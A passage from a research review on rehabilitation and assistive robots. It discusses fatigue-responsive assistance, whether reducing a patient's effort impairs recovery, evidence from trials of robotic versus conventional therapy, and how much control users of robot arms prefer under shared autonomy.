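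The software's detection of fatigue and the person's own report often came minutes apart. Both times were available for seven people in the group that controlled the resistance by reporting fatigue. In five of them, the software detected fatigue from EMG 1.4 to 5.4 minutes before they reported it, while the other two reported it first. The instructions help explain the delay, since people were told to report fatigue when they were in pain or unable to continue.

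### Evidence from patients

There is less evidence from patients. *AI-driven hybrid rehabilitation* combines a robot with electrical stimulation of the muscles, and adjusts the stimulation when software classifies the EMG as showing fatigue. Three men with stroke tested the system and improved in range of motion and torque, but that is too few people to show that responding to fatigue caused the gains.

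In *Hybrid robot & FES rehabilitation after stroke*, Cazenave, Höhler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned patients in the first months after stroke to a robot, electrical stimulation or both, and analysed 32 of them, most with severe impairment. The patients followed a moving target with the wrist for 12 seconds at a time, with three-second breaks that they could extend on request. Muscular fatigue did not rise significantly, but the analysis covered only 40 of these trials, or about ten minutes with the standard breaks, and the help depended on tracking error, not fatigue. The study therefore gives better evidence that patients can tolerate short bouts with breaks than of how a robot should respond when they tire. Li and colleagues' fatigue experiment in healthy people was also inconclusive.

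None of these studies compared different responses to the same fatigue in patients, so the choice has to be based on how each response changes the exercise.

### Help, rest or carry on

More help from the robot lets the patient keep moving and reduces the strain on a tired arm. This suits the man with the wheelchair-mounted arm, but in therapy it means the patient practices less. In the sawing experiment, for example, muscle activity fell to less than a third. More help can also make the patient's movement look better than it is, because the robot now produces much of it. Peternel and colleagues acknowledge that a robot may copy a worse movement if it learns from a person who is already tired.

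An easier task, such as a lower shelf or a lighter load, also reduces the force she needs, but she still completes the movement herself. Thacham Poyil and colleagues describe repetition as important for relearning movement, and increasing resistance as the key to building strength. Halving the resistance may therefore suit a patient practising coordination but hold back one trying to get stronger.

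A rest stops practice but restores force and gives the patient time to recover her usual way of moving. In the group with fixed breaks, four of ten people said afterwards that they were not fatigued, despite working against the highest resistance. How long a rest should last is less clear. Thacham Poyil and colleagues mention studies in which performance recovered after a rest while EMG signs of fatigue continued to progress, so the time to restart could depend on which of the two the robot uses.

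The robot can also shift the work to different muscles. In *A selective muscle fatigue management approach to ergonomic human-robot co-manipulation*, Peternel, Fang and colleagues (2019) had a robot change the direction of force during polishing and drilling so that a tired muscle group could relax while another took over. In therapy, switching from lifting to pushing would keep the session going but would not give the tired muscles the practice they need.

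Patients also switch muscle groups on their own. Before their experiment, Octavia and colleagues had noticed some people with multiple sclerosis using the shoulder, neck and trunk to compensate during robot training. They warn that this can cause muscle soreness and longer-term disorders. A robot that switches muscle groups can choose a movement that is safe for the joints, whereas a tired patient uses any movement that still gets her hand to the target.

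Sometimes the robot should carry on unchanged. In progressive resistance exercise, people repeat a movement until they tire, rest, and face more resistance as they get stronger, so a robot that prevents all fatigue could undermine the training. People also tire at different rates. *Industrial-grade collaborative robots for motor rehabilitation after stroke and spinal cord injury* describes an experiment in which eight healthy people did leg exercise with a robot and electrical stimulation. Four became faster and stronger with repetition and four tired, so a fixed schedule of extra help would have been wrong for half of them.

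When the woman at the therapy robot clearly loses force, a short rest seems the best first response, followed by an easier task if her force does not return. Extra help makes more sense when she cannot do even the easier task. Compensation or pain during a movement is a reason to stop it at once, whatever the fatigue estimate.

### When help produces the signs of fatigue

Fatigue can start the same drift towards automation as error does. In the running example, a reach takes 10 newtons, and the patient's effort settles at two thirds of the force the robot leaves to her. Suppose a robot treats any lasting drop of half a newton in her effort as fatigue and responds by permanently adding 1 newton of help.

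A person starts by lifting with 6.7 newtons, then gets distracted and lifts less for a while. The robot treats this as fatigue and adds one newton of help. When she is paying attention again, she settles at 6 newtons, and the robot treats the 0.7-newton drop as more fatigue and adds another newton. After ten such rounds the robot carries the whole load, although her arm has not tired. If she notices that the robot helps more when she eases off, she may also start easing off sooner.

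EMG can help a robot distinguish fatigue from lower force. In Thacham Poyil and colleagues' data, median frequency and amplitude never fell together, which they take as evidence of fatigue. A robot could require that pattern before it helps, though a patient with central fatigue might not show it because her muscles receive a weaker signal. Making the help temporary is a simpler safeguard. The rowing robot raised its resistance again once the muscles had recovered, and a therapy robot could return to its earlier level of help after a rest.

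Ignoring fatigue causes the opposite mistake. Suppose another patient can produce 12 newtons at first, and a reach takes 10. The robot supplies 4 newtons and she supplies the other 6, half of her capability. Her reaches succeed, so the robot withdraws a newton every ten minutes. After half an hour she has to supply 9 newtons, but her capability has fallen to 8, so she fails even though she is working as hard as she can. A controller with forgetting would restore some help as her error grew, but only after the reach had gone wrong.

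### Stopping early and refusing to stop

A patient may ask to stop while her arm could do more. This is quite likely after stroke or in multiple sclerosis, because exhaustion and muscle force are only loosely related. A high estimate of her remaining capability does not show that her report is wrong, since exhaustion is a symptom in its own right and she may need energy for the rest of her day. But the estimate is useful to the therapist, who can suggest a pause or a lighter exercise before ending the session. If it had also shown a steep loss of muscle capability, suggesting more practice would be harder to justify.

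Other patients insist on continuing. According to *Research on rehabilitation robot control based on port-Hamiltonian systems*, patients often use excessive force to reach their training goals, which speeds up fatigue and raises the risk of injury. A game score can encourage this. If the patient leans forward to get her hand onto the shelf, a robot that measures only her hand counts the reach as a success. Sensors on the trunk and shoulder would detect the compensation before she felt any pain.

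A fatigue estimate cannot settle the ethical question of whether anyone may overrule the person. The estimate is also least certain in the patients for whom it matters most. Mugnosso, Marini and colleagues (2018), in *Muscle fatigue assessment during robot-mediated movements*, note that clinics lack a standard, objective measure of fatigue, and tested their own robot-based measure on 40 healthy young adults.

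## Does making patients work harder improve their recovery?

Designers who make a robot withdraw help to keep a patient working assume that less effort now means less recovery later. If that is wrong, patients lose nothing by slacking, and the robot might as well give them all the help they seem to want. Measurements of force, muscle activity and oxygen use show that help can change how hard people work during a session. It is much harder to find out whether this affects what they can do months later.

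### Why help might slow learning

*Review of control strategies for robotic movement training after neurologic injury* describes the guidance hypothesis from motor learning research, which holds that people may learn some movements less well when they are physically guided. One reason is that guidance changes the task. A patient who practises while a robot carries half the weight of her arm learns to lift only half of what she must lift without it. Guidance also means she doesn't have to work out how to do the movement herself.

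The same review proposes a "slacking hypothesis" that a robot could reduce recovery if it leads people to put less force, energy or attention into training.

The two hypotheses make different predictions when two groups try equally hard but one gets more help. The guidance hypothesis predicts that the group with more help will learn less, because it practised a different task. The slacking hypothesis predicts no such loss, because both groups made the same effort.

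A third argument is that practice teaches most when its difficulty suits the learner's skill, as Guadagnoli and Lee (2004) proposed in their challenge point framework. A patient who hits every target has few errors to learn from, while one who misses every target may not be able to tell what to change. Balasubramanian describes a similar pattern for motivation, with boredom when the challenge is too low and frustration when it is too high. If these accounts are right, withdrawing help would benefit a patient who finds the exercise easy and harm one who is already failing.

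Passive movement is the extreme case, in which the patient contributes nothing. *Robot-Assisted Therapy in Upper Extremity Hemiparesis* reports that Lynch and colleagues found no advantage in motor recovery from intensive machine-driven arm movement over low-intensity usual care. Moving the arm is therefore probably not enough by itself, but this comparison doesn't show how much better active practice on the same machine would have been. In *Robot Fully Assisted Upper-Limb Functional Movements Against Gravity to Drive Recovery* (2022), Caimmi, Giovanzana and colleagues gave 19 people with chronic stroke 12 sessions of fully assisted reaching and hand-to-mouth movements. All 19 had the same treatment, so this study doesn't show how passive movement compares with active practice either.

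### Robots compared with therapists

Reinkensmeyer, Wolbrecht and colleagues (2012) later tested Pneu-WREX, the arm robot whose controller includes forgetting, in a clinical trial (*Comparison of 3D, Assist-as-Needed Robotic Arm/Hand Movement Training Provided with Pneu-WREX*). They randomly assigned people with moderate to severe weakness after a stroke to train with the robot or do conventional exercises. Both groups had 24 one-hour sessions supervised by a physical therapist, and the analysis covered 26 people.

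The robot group gained 3.0 points on the 66-point Fugl-Meyer Assessment, and the other group gained 0.9. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.07), even though the researchers used a one-sided test, which can detect only a difference in the robot's favour. Three months later, the robot group had largely kept its Fugl-Meyer gain but had lost its gains in grip strength and in the Box and Block Test, which counts how many blocks a person can move in a minute.

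Even a clear advantage would not have shown that the robot worked by preventing slacking, because the two groups also did different exercises. The robot group played games, such as taking groceries off a shelf, and moved the arm freely against gravity. The other group stretched, practised everyday tasks and did strengthening exercises with the arm supported on a table. The same laboratory had earlier found that T-WREX, an arm support with no motors, also reduced impairment more than table-top exercise. The benefit may therefore come from the games or from practising in three dimensions.

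Larger bodies of evidence have the same limitation. Reinkensmeyer and colleagues note that robots have typically done about as well as therapists giving the same amount of therapy, including in a multi-site trial of MIT-MANUS. More recent reviews find small average benefits, but not always on the same measure. The meta-analysis of 90 trials that Balasubramanian cites found a small improvement in impairment but none in the capacity to do tasks. *Artificial intelligence in rehabilitation* describes a network meta-analysis, which combines direct and indirect comparisons between treatments, with nearly the opposite result. Robots and other technology improved scores on the Action Research Arm Test, in which people grip and move objects, but did not significantly improve Fugl-Meyer scores or independence in daily life.

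Choudhuri, Solomon and colleagues (2026), in *Effect of robotic assistance on upper-limb sensorimotor recovery*, explain that comparing robot sessions with therapist sessions cannot isolate the effect of the robot's help, because the sessions also differ in the movements patients practise, the intensity and amount of practice, the feedback and the surroundings. The effect of patients' effort is even harder to isolate, because a robot could lead patients to try less hard on every movement and still match a therapist's results by fitting in more movements.

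### More help compared with less

Choudhuri and colleagues therefore looked for randomised trials in which both groups trained under similar conditions and differed mainly in the help the robot gave. They found 13 trials, with 369 participants, and could combine Fugl-Meyer scores from nine. Six of the nine compared more physical help with less or none, all in stroke patients.

| More help versus less | People analysed | Training | Average Fugl-Meyer gain, more help | Average Fugl-Meyer gain, less help |
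|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand robot HWARD: help in every session or in half of them | 13 | 15 sessions of 1.5 hours | 9.1 | 5.8 |
| Hand exoskeleton: help or none | 19 | 20 sessions of 1 hour | 5.1 | 5.7 |
| Finger robot FINGER: high or low help | 30 | 9 sessions of 1 hour | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| Tabletop arm robot: help or none | 19 | 2 weeks, about 35 minutes a session | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Arm exoskeleton: motors or unpowered support | 19 | 20 sessions of 30 minutes | 2.6 | 5.4 |
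| FINGER: physical help or on-screen help only | 30 | 9 sessions of 2 hours | 3.8 | 2.3 |

Susanto, Tong and colleagues (2015) found no significant difference between the two groups in the hand exoskeleton trial, *Efficacy of robot-assisted fingers training in chronic stroke survivors*.

*Robotic Assistance for Training Finger Movement Using a Hebbian Model* (2017) addresses the guidance hypothesis most directly, by comparing high and low help. People with chronic stroke moved two fingers to hit notes in a musical game. The robot gave one group enough help to hit 82% of the targets and the other enough to hit 55%. The researchers kept the number and size of the movements, and the effort, the same for both groups.

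After about 8,000 movements each, both groups had improved. A month after training, their gains on the main measure, the Box and Block Test, did not differ. More help did not noticeably impair learning, although the guidance hypothesis predicts that it would. But the trial cannot show whether slacking matters, because the researchers deliberately kept effort equal between the groups.

The meta-analysis by Choudhuri and colleagues has the same gap. It excluded seven trials because effort or engagement probably differed between the groups. Two of these compared active with passive movement, three compared assistance with resistance, and two used robots that enlarged the patient's errors. Excluding them was sensible in a review of assistance, but they were the trials most likely to show what happens when patients work harder.

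The reviewers combined nine trials and found an average effect of 0.425 in favour of the experimental groups. This is a standardised mean difference, the difference between the groups' average gains divided by how much gains vary from person to person. Its 95% confidence interval ran from −0.007 to 0.858, so the true average effect could be close to zero or quite large. The reviewers rated the certainty of the evidence as low.

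That average does not measure the value of more help, because in the other three trials both groups had help, and only the experimental group's help adapted to the patient or followed their intention. Combining only the six trials in the table, using the reviewers' figures and the same type of model, gives an effect of about 0.15, with an interval from −0.24 to 0.55. These trials therefore don't show whether extra help by itself does a little good or a little harm.

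The evidence from the six trials also depends heavily on HWARD, the only one with a large effect. *The effects of error-augmentation versus error-reduction paradigms in robotic therapy* reports that the seven HWARD participants who had help throughout were on average 14 months past their stroke, while the other six were 58 months past. The second group was also older and started with higher Fugl-Meyer scores, which left less room to improve. With only 13 participants, these differences could account for much of the result.

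### Help that depends on the patient

Trials that compare different kinds of help test more directly whether effort matters. In one of the nine trials, Cho and Song (2019) gave 38 people with mild impairment 18 sessions of reaching practice, half with assist-as-needed help and half with a constant guiding force. The assist-as-needed group gained 4.0 Fugl-Meyer points and the other group 2.0, a significant difference. This fits the slacking hypothesis if constant guidance made people do less. But the outcome measures were clinical scores and movement speed, not effort, so the trial does not show that a difference in effort caused the difference in recovery.

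In a smaller trial among the 13, Ellis, Sukal-Moulton and Dewald (2009) trained 14 people with chronic stroke three times a week for eight weeks. The robot always carried the arm's full weight for half of them and gradually reduced its support for the other half. The second group improved more in strength, speed and the area they could reach. These gains are useful, but they are close to what the exercise trained and don't show that people used the arm more at home.

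Frullo, Elinger and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of Assist-As-Needed Upper Extremity Robotic Therapy after Incomplete Spinal Cord Injury*, tested the same idea in people who had been injured an average of 16 years earlier. The assist-as-needed controller adjusted both its help and the time allowed for each movement, while the simpler controller helped only after the patient pushed past a force threshold set by the therapist. Each person had ten 90-minute sessions for the elbow and wrist.

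Neither group improved significantly on the Action Research Arm Test, the main outcome, and the groups did not differ. The researchers had calculated that 20 people needed to finish the trial, but only 14 of the 17 who enrolled completed the training, so a modest benefit could easily have gone undetected.

Tests with the robot's motors off gave a slightly better result. In one of the four joint movements, tilting the wrist sideways, only the assist-as-needed group improved significantly in speed and smoothness. These tests used the training device and movements similar to those practiced in training, so a patient could do better on them without being able to do more with her arm elsewhere.

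Two trials with brain recordings raise a different possibility, that trying to move matters even when the muscles produce little force. In the first, 30 people with severe impairment had 20 sessions with a motorised hand brace. For 16 of them, the brace moved when brain activity indicated that they intended to move, while for the others it moved regardless of their intention. The group of 16 gained 3.4 points on a 54-point version of the Fugl-Meyer scale, and the other group gained 0.35.

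Frolov and colleagues (2017) tried a similar method with 74 people, who imagined opening the affected hand while an exoskeleton moved it. The group whose brain activity controlled the exoskeleton gained 4.7 points, and the group whose exoskeleton moved at random gained 2.7. The difference was not significant, and the training was shorter.

If the first result holds up, a robot that judges only by force would misjudge these patients' effort. Balasubramanian and the finger trial paper both discuss how help that follows an attempt could aid recovery. Movement sends signals from the muscles and joints to the brain, which may strengthen the connections between those signals and the attempt just before them. This is a form of Hebbian learning, in which connections between neurons strengthen when the neurons are active together. On this account, help is useful when it completes a movement the patient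 is trying to make.

### Success, motivation and repetition

The strongest reason to give more help is that a patient who succeeds may keep practising. In the finger trial, the group with more help was more motivated. It also did better on Fugl-Meyer score and pinch strength, particularly among people with more severe finger impairment. These were secondary outcomes, and Choudhuri and colleagues describe the differences as trends. The groups' Fugl-Meyer scores differed by only half a point immediately after training.

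That trial could not show whether people liked the help itself or just hitting more targets. To separate the two, Farrens, Reinsdorf and colleagues (2025), in *Variants of active assist robotic therapy*, had 46 stroke survivors play finger games while software kept their success rate at about 80%. One group received physical help. A second received only virtual help, in which the software exaggerated their movements on the screen or made the game easier. A third received physical help but had to get some of the game's information by feeling the position of their fingers or thumb.

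The first group rated its motivation at 5.57 on average and the virtual group at 4.97, on a scale with a midpoint of 4. The two groups had similar success in the games, but people with virtual help agreed much more strongly that they "couldn't do the activity well" (3.9 against 2.1), so they could apparently tell that scoring well didn't mean they were moving well.

However, physical help did not guarantee motivation. The third group needed more help than the first and rated its motivation lowest, at 4.65, probably because the games were harder. Farrens and colleagues also cite earlier work on home exercise, in which people persevered most when they succeeded 80 to 90% of the time and less when they succeeded more often. A robot that ensures every attempt succeeds could therefore reduce motivation as well as effort.

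Higher motivation does not necessarily lead to better function. Participants trained for three weeks in total. The physical-help group gained more on the Fugl-Meyer scale than the virtual-help group, but the difference was not significant. Choudhuri and colleagues report that hand function improved significantly with virtual help. The form of help that patients found more motivating was not clearly more effective.

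Motivation may matter more outside a trial, where nobody has scheduled the sessions. In the Pneu-WREX trial, people who had trained mainly with the robot preferred it, found it less boring and thought they would be more likely to complete the robot programme at home. People who had mainly done conventional exercises, and had used the robot for half an hour a week, also preferred it, though less strongly. Patients could well be better off with a slightly less demanding exercise if they would abandon a harder one.

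Help can also let patients practise more. *Robot-Assisted Therapy in Upper Extremity Hemiparesis* cites a trial by Hsieh and colleagues in which people with chronic stroke improved more when they did more robot-assisted repetitions. It also describes a trial in which the robot had no advantage over usual care, but that trial limited robot training to 60 movement attempts an hour, the low number typical of usual care.

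Repetition could offset slacking. In the example of the reach that needs 10 newtons of lift, the patient lifts with 6.7 newtons without help and with 4 newtons when the robot's forgetting factor is 0.9. Suppose she gives up after 20 failed reaches without help but completes 100 with it. Multiplying her force by the number of reaches gives 134 without help and 400 with it. If recovery depends on this total, the robot has tripled her useful practice while reducing her effort on each reach by 40%. If only lifts near her limit count, most of the extra reaches may contribute little to her recovery. Choudhuri and colleagues found no linear relation between the amount of training and the benefit of assistance, but they had only nine small trials, too few to rule one out.

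This argument applies best to patients with severe impairment, who can do very little without help. *Impact of the robotic-assistance level on upper extremity function in stroke patients* recommends more help for people with severe to moderate impairment and less for people with milder impairment. But the researchers did not randomly assign the level of help, so people who received more may have differed in other ways from those who received less.

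Other differences between patients could matter too. *Robot-assisted reaching exercise promotes arm movement recovery in chronic hemiparetic stroke* suggests that help might suit people with a poor sense of limb position, strong spasticity or a limp arm soon after a stroke. In the later finger trial, people with a poor sense of finger position benefited less from the training overall. If help works partly by giving the brain accurate signals about movement, these people may benefit less from it.

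### From effort in a session to lasting function

The premise holds only if a controller raises effort, the extra effort produces learning, and the learning lasts and carries over to daily life. The evidence is strongest for the first step, mainly because of the Pneu-WREX experiments with and without forgetting.

The best evidence for the second step is indirect. The healthy walkers on the treadmill seemed to learn less when the robot was slow to withdraw its help, but a few minutes of adapting to a push may have little in common with regaining strength and control after a stroke.

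Making practice harder has not consistently produced better long-term results. *Review of control strategies for robotic movement training after neurologic injury* reports that robots that amplified people's errors produced short-term improvements in reaching and walking that ordinary practice did not, but the long-term benefits were unknown. The review also describes Guided Force Training, which is intended to make the weaker arm do the work. People improved with it and applied some of what they learned to everyday tasks, but they gained no more than people who practised reaching freely or had conventional occupational therapy.

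A direct test would randomly assign patients to high or low effort on the same robot while keeping their success rate and number of movements equal. Researchers could vary effort through the instructions they give, as in Israel and colleagues' walking study. They would have to measure effort in every session and test function without the robot several months later. They would also need to record how much patients used the arm at home, to check for nonuse.

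Such a trial would need to be much larger than most in this field. If higher effort added 2 Fugl-Meyer points, and individual gains varied as much as in the robot group of the Pneu-WREX trial, each group would need about 95 people for an 80% chance of detecting the difference with the usual two-sided test. The largest trial in the meta-analysis had 74 people in total.

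## How much help do users of assistive arms and wheelchairs want?

The man with the wheelchair-mounted arm is not in therapy, so the reasons for making a stroke patient work don't apply to him. If he only wanted the cup quickly, the robot should do everything it reliably can. Several studies suggest that many users would rather do some of the work themselves, but the studies are small, and later papers sometimes overstate the earlier results.

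### Blending two commands

In shared autonomy, the arm follows a mixture of the user's command and one that the software computes. Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025), in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, give the usual formula:

output = α·robot + (1 − α)·user

α is the arbitration weight. At 0 the user steers alone, and at 1 the software does. Each command is a velocity, with a direction and a speed.

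Suppose he pushes the joystick to the right while the software tries to move the arm forward to the cup at the same speed. With α at 0.25, the arm moves three parts right for every part forward, about 18 degrees away from where he is steering. The table also shows the case where the two commands nearly agree.

| α | Turn away from the user's command, commands 90 degrees apart | The same, commands 30 degrees apart |
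|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 18 degrees | 7 degrees |
| 0.5 | 45 degrees | 15 degrees |
| 0.75 | 72 degrees | 23 degrees |
| 1 | 90 degrees | 30 degrees |

The same α can therefore feel like a slight correction or a takeover, depending on how much the software's command differs from his. If both commands point the same way, even an α of 1 does not change the arm's direction. If they are equal and opposite, an α of 0.5 stops the arm.

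Blending can also slow the arm. At an α of 0.5, two perpendicular commands of equal speed move the arm at 71% of that speed. Collier and colleagues' system avoids this by blending only the directions and taking the speed from the joystick. The arm does not move unless the user pushes the joystick, so even at an α of 1 the user decides when it starts and stops.

Something has to set α. In a much-cited paper of 2013, Dragan and Srinivasa described shared control as a blend of this kind, and many systems since then raise α as the software becomes more confident about which object the user wants. Gopinath, Jain and Argall (2016), in *Human-in-the-Loop Optimization of Shared Autonomy in Assistive Robotics*, calculate confidence as

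confidence = w₁·agreement + w₂·e^(−d)

Agreement measures how well the user's command matches the one that would take the arm to a given object, and d is the distance to that object. The weights w₁ and w₂ depend on the task. The software scores every object it knows about and helps the user reach the one with the highest score. It gives no help when confidence is below a lower threshold. Between that threshold and an upper one, α rises linearly with confidence to its maximum.

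With invented thresholds of 0.3 and 0.8 and a maximum α of 0.7, a confidence of 0.5 gives an α of 0.28. The user can refuse help by steering away from the object, which lowers the agreement and therefore α. But he has less influence over the distance term. Suppose he is reaching past the cup for a letter that the software does not recognise, and both weights are 0.5. When the hand passes a tenth of a metre from the cup, confidence is 0.45 even if his command shows no agreement, so α is 0.21 and the arm bends towards the cup.

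Confidence about the goal also doesn't show that he wants help reaching it. Another approach is to help when the user seems to be struggling. In *Characterization of Assistive Robot Arm Teleoperation*, Nejati Javaremi and Argall (2020) looked for signs of struggle in 20 people, eight with spinal cord injury, as they did household tasks with a robot arm. The participants controlled the arm with a joystick, head switches and a sip-and-puff device, which turns breaths through a tube into commands.

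People rated tasks as harder when they gave commands more often, switched modes more and steered less smoothly. The smoothness of the arm's path correlated most strongly with difficulty, at −0.47 in the injured group and −0.65 in the uninjured group. In the injured group, smoothness accounted for only about 22% of the variation in difficulty. Some of that 22% may reflect differences between devices rather than moment-to-moment difficulty, because smoothness also depended on which device people used. Heart rate variability did not predict difficulty.

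Even a perfect measure of how much a user is struggling would not show whether they want the robot to help. The most direct way to find out is to let users set the level of help themselves.

### Giving up speed to keep control

Gopinath and colleagues let 17 people, four of whom had spinal cord injuries, set their own level of assistance. Participants first tried steering without help and with three preset levels of assistance. They then asked an operator for "more" or "a little less" until satisfied, which took 15 minutes at most. Each person did this for two tasks, reaching to grasp and reaching to scoop, for a total of 34 rounds of tuning.

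In seven rounds, people chose a setting that was clearly slower than the highest preset, and in 14 they chose one that needed more mode switches. They had already tried the highest preset, so they knew a faster option existed. This is good evidence that some people want more from an arm than speed. But outside those seven slower rounds, the chosen setting was not clearly slower in the other 27, so most people were not giving up much time.

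When tuning for the second task, the injured participants raised the assistance on average, while the uninjured participants lowered it, although their performance got worse. Four men are too few to represent people with spinal cord injuries, but the result is a reason for caution about the many studies that recruit only healthy volunteers. Healthy volunteers don't depend on the arm for daily tasks such as eating, and they may treat a difficult one as an interesting challenge.

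A longer study, with ten people who had spinal cord injuries, is often cited as evidence that users prefer to steer. In *On the Relationship between Autonomy, Performance, and Satisfaction*, Kim, Hazlett and colleagues randomly assigned each person to one of two modes for three weekly sessions. In the manual mode, users gave separate commands for the position and angle of the gripper. In the automatic mode, they clicked on an object in a camera image and the arm fetched it. The six objects stood on two shelves, one at counter height and one near the floor.

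Afterwards, participants rated the arm's effect on their competence, adaptability and self-esteem from −3 to 3. The manual group averaged 2.19 and the automatic group 2.00. With ten people, the difference could easily be due to chance, and the automatic group scored higher on self-esteem. Each person used only one mode, so none of them could say which they preferred, although Collier and colleagues describe them as comparing the two.

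The firmer finding, from *How Autonomy Impacts Performance and Satisfaction* (Kim, Knudsen and colleagues, 2012), is that the automatic mode took significantly less effort but did not raise satisfaction to match. A possible reason comes from the earlier report, in which people in the automatic group who needed more clicks were much less satisfied (a correlation of −0.90). In the manual group, the correlation was only −0.30. Kim and colleagues conclude that people tolerate their own poor performance more readily than a machine's. That is plausible, but each correlation comes from a handful of people.

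In *Exploring Control Authority Preferences in Robotic Arm Assistance for Power Wheelchair Users*, by contrast, the same ten power wheelchair users tried three kinds of control. None had operated a robot arm before, and each used one to prepare popcorn three times. The first time, touching a marker on a screen started a prepared sequence of movements. The second time, they did everything with a joystick. The third time, they could ask for help whenever they liked, and a researcher with a game controller played the part of the software.

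The joystick took longer and was significantly more demanding mentally. Seven of the ten participants still preferred it, three preferred help on request, and nobody preferred the prepared sequences. Participants spoke of independence and a sense of accomplishment, and one said, "No, no the software could not have done it better than me." They also wanted to keep the joystick for the parts of the task where they failed most often, so a robot that treated failure as a request for help would have annoyed them.

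Their behavior was less one-sided than their stated preferences. In the third run, seven people asked for help, so at least four of those who preferred the joystick also handed over part of the task. Some could not see past the arm, one had grown tired, and one did not want to spill the kernels. Others said they would like the software as a backup for days when they were ill. Their requests for help are compatible with their stated preference for the joystick if they wanted to control the arm themselves and have help available when they asked for it.

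*Exploring Control Authority Preferences in Robotic Arm Assistance for Power Wheelchair Users* also gives reasons to expect less enthusiasm for the joystick elsewhere. Participants always used the joystick after the prepared sequences, when they already knew the task. The researchers recruited them at a sports event for veterans, which attracts competitive people, and eight of the ten could already drink from a cup without help. Current owners of robot arms have far less use of their own arms. In earlier interviews cited in the paper, owners found automation useful for repetitive or precise work.

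### Sense of agency

Many participants said they wanted to feel in control. Psychologists call the experience of causing and controlling an action the sense of agency. According to the comparator model, a leading account of this sense, the brain compares the expected outcome of an action with the actual one. A noticeable mismatch, such as when the man steers right and the arm goes forward, weakens the sense of agency.

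Researchers can ask people how much control they felt, or they can gauge agency indirectly by asking people to estimate the delay between an action and its effect. People tend to underestimate this delay when they caused the effect themselves.

Collier and colleagues had 24 participants, most of them young adults from the general population, use a joystick to bring a robot arm to a small can. The attempts came in pairs, and for the second attempt in each pair the researchers set α to 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1 without saying which. Participants then rated statements about that attempt, such as whether the arm moved "as if it was obeying my will". Ratings fell on every statement as α rose. Changes in α at the very top or bottom of the scale seemed to matter less than changes in the middle. People could usually notice a difference in α of 0.2, but most could not notice one of 0.1.

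People tended to feel more in control when the gripper took a longer, less efficient path (correlation 0.52). This correlation is moderate, and it does not show that a user must give up agency to get a short path. α affects both measures, so they would be correlated even if neither influenced the other. The 120 data points are also not fully independent, because each person contributed five. In some attempts with a high α, the path was close to the shortest possible and people still rated their agency above neutral.

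In those attempts, the person and the software may have been steering the same way. Collier and colleagues measured the angle between the user's command and the arm's movement (the turn in the table above). The angles were larger when agency ratings were below neutral. A robot can compute this angle as it moves, so they suggest using it to monitor users' sense of agency and keep that sense from falling too far. They add that the angle may capture only the immediate feeling of control and not a person's considered judgement.

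The angle could also mislead a robot. A user who finds that the arm does not respond to his steering may give up and push the joystick the way the arm is already going. The angle then drops to zero, as it would if the robot were following him. Unless the robot sometimes asked him what he wanted, it would wrongly register that he agreed with its motion.

The software in this study was given the object people were supposed to grasp, so it never moved toward the wrong one, yet people's ratings of their agency still fell. Agency could fall further at home, where the software has to infer which object the person wants.

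In the second part of the study, participants set α themselves with a dial, which they could turn before or during each attempt. They grasped a bottle, which was easy, and a golf ball on a tee, which was difficult. In 53.6% of the 192 attempts, the average α was at or near 0.5. The dial started at 0.5 every time, so these averages don't establish that people want to share control equally. Participants could have left it there because they liked the setting, did not care or had no attention to spare while steering. In two thirds of the attempts, α did not change after the attempt began, and in only 15.6% did it change enough for people to notice.

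The attempts away from the starting value are more informative. About 20% were near an α of 1 and fewer than 5% were at 0, even though the researchers had removed one reason to use automation by telling people that speed did not matter. The same group felt less agency at high α but chose it far more often than no help. They valued agency, but apparently not above everything else, and at an α of 1 they still controlled the arm's speed and could stop it.

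Collier and colleagues say their findings cannot be applied directly to disabled users, who may experience agency differently. They also cite studies in which automation increased the sense of agency. People who can seldom make the arm do what they intend without assistance may well feel more in control when software makes it do so.

### Users who want the robot to do more

Bhattacharjee, Gordon and colleagues (2020), in *Is More Autonomy Always Better?*, had a robot feed fruit to ten people with severe mobility impairments. In the least automated version, the user chose the angle of the fork, how the food approached the mouth and when the robot brought it. Other versions automated one of these decisions. The researchers also made the robot fail on purpose in some trials to see how people reacted.

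Ratings of the versions did not differ significantly, either in the laboratory or among eight more people who watched videos online. Collier and colleagues cite the study as showing that people tended to prefer more effort and more control. The ratings trended that way, but the data are too weak to establish either preference. Automating one decision out of three did not noticeably reduce the effort, so participants had little to gain from it. Even the least automated robot planned and carried out every movement itself, so nobody had to steer the arm by hand, which is slow. A feeding took about a minute and a half on average.

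The six people with the most severe limitations gave the robot significantly higher ratings for control and effort, and on the average of all the questions about autonomy. These ratings show that they accepted the robot more readily, not that they wanted a particular level of automation. But one of them, who was paralysed from the neck down, disliked going step by step and wanted to give a single command and let the robot decide everything else. "But what I do want to control is the speed," he said.

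A single α cannot represent that wish, because he wants to decide what he eats and how fast it comes toward him but does not care about the angle of the fork. The blended arm that takes its direction from the software and its speed from the joystick comes closer to what he wants, although a joystick would be no use to him.

On average, participants said they would accept a robot that failed to pick up food about 30% of the time, and one that made errors bringing it to the mouth about 25% of the time. These tolerances are high, but in the experiment the robot always recovered after one try. One man preferred automation until something went wrong, and then wanted the robot to ask him what to do. People preferred voice commands when eating alone and a tablet when eating with someone else, since talking to a robot interrupts a conversation.

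An earlier study by Dragan and Srinivasa also found that preferences depended on circumstances. According to Collier and colleagues' summary, how aggressively people wanted the robot to help varied with how well it predicted their intentions and how complex they found the task.

The clearest recent preference for automation comes from people who used brain signals to control robots. In *Levels of shared autonomy in brain-robot interfaces* (Douglas, Di Vincenzo and colleagues, 2026), 30 healthy adults worked in pairs in a simulated kitchen, each controlling a robot that could serve food or drink. They selected objects by looking at them and chose between actions by imagining movements, which electrodes on the scalp picked up. They clenched their jaws to cancel mistakes.

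In the most manual mode, users drove the robot by looking at arrows. In the shared mode, they looked at a place and the robot went there. In full automation, they chose only a meal and a drink. Participants generally preferred full automation. They found it easier to use and rated its workload significantly lower than that of the other two modes, whose workload ratings did not differ from each other.

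*Brain-controlled assistive robots work best when they share the workload with users* (Setionago, 2026) reports that pairs in the study completed the task in 80% of trials with shared control, the middle mode, and in 66.7% with full automation. If each of the 15 pairs did the task once in each mode, that is 12 successes against 10. Full automation relied on noisy brain signals to choose the food, while shared control could also use the much more accurate eye tracker. The extra successes may have come from the eye tracker rather than from sharing control.

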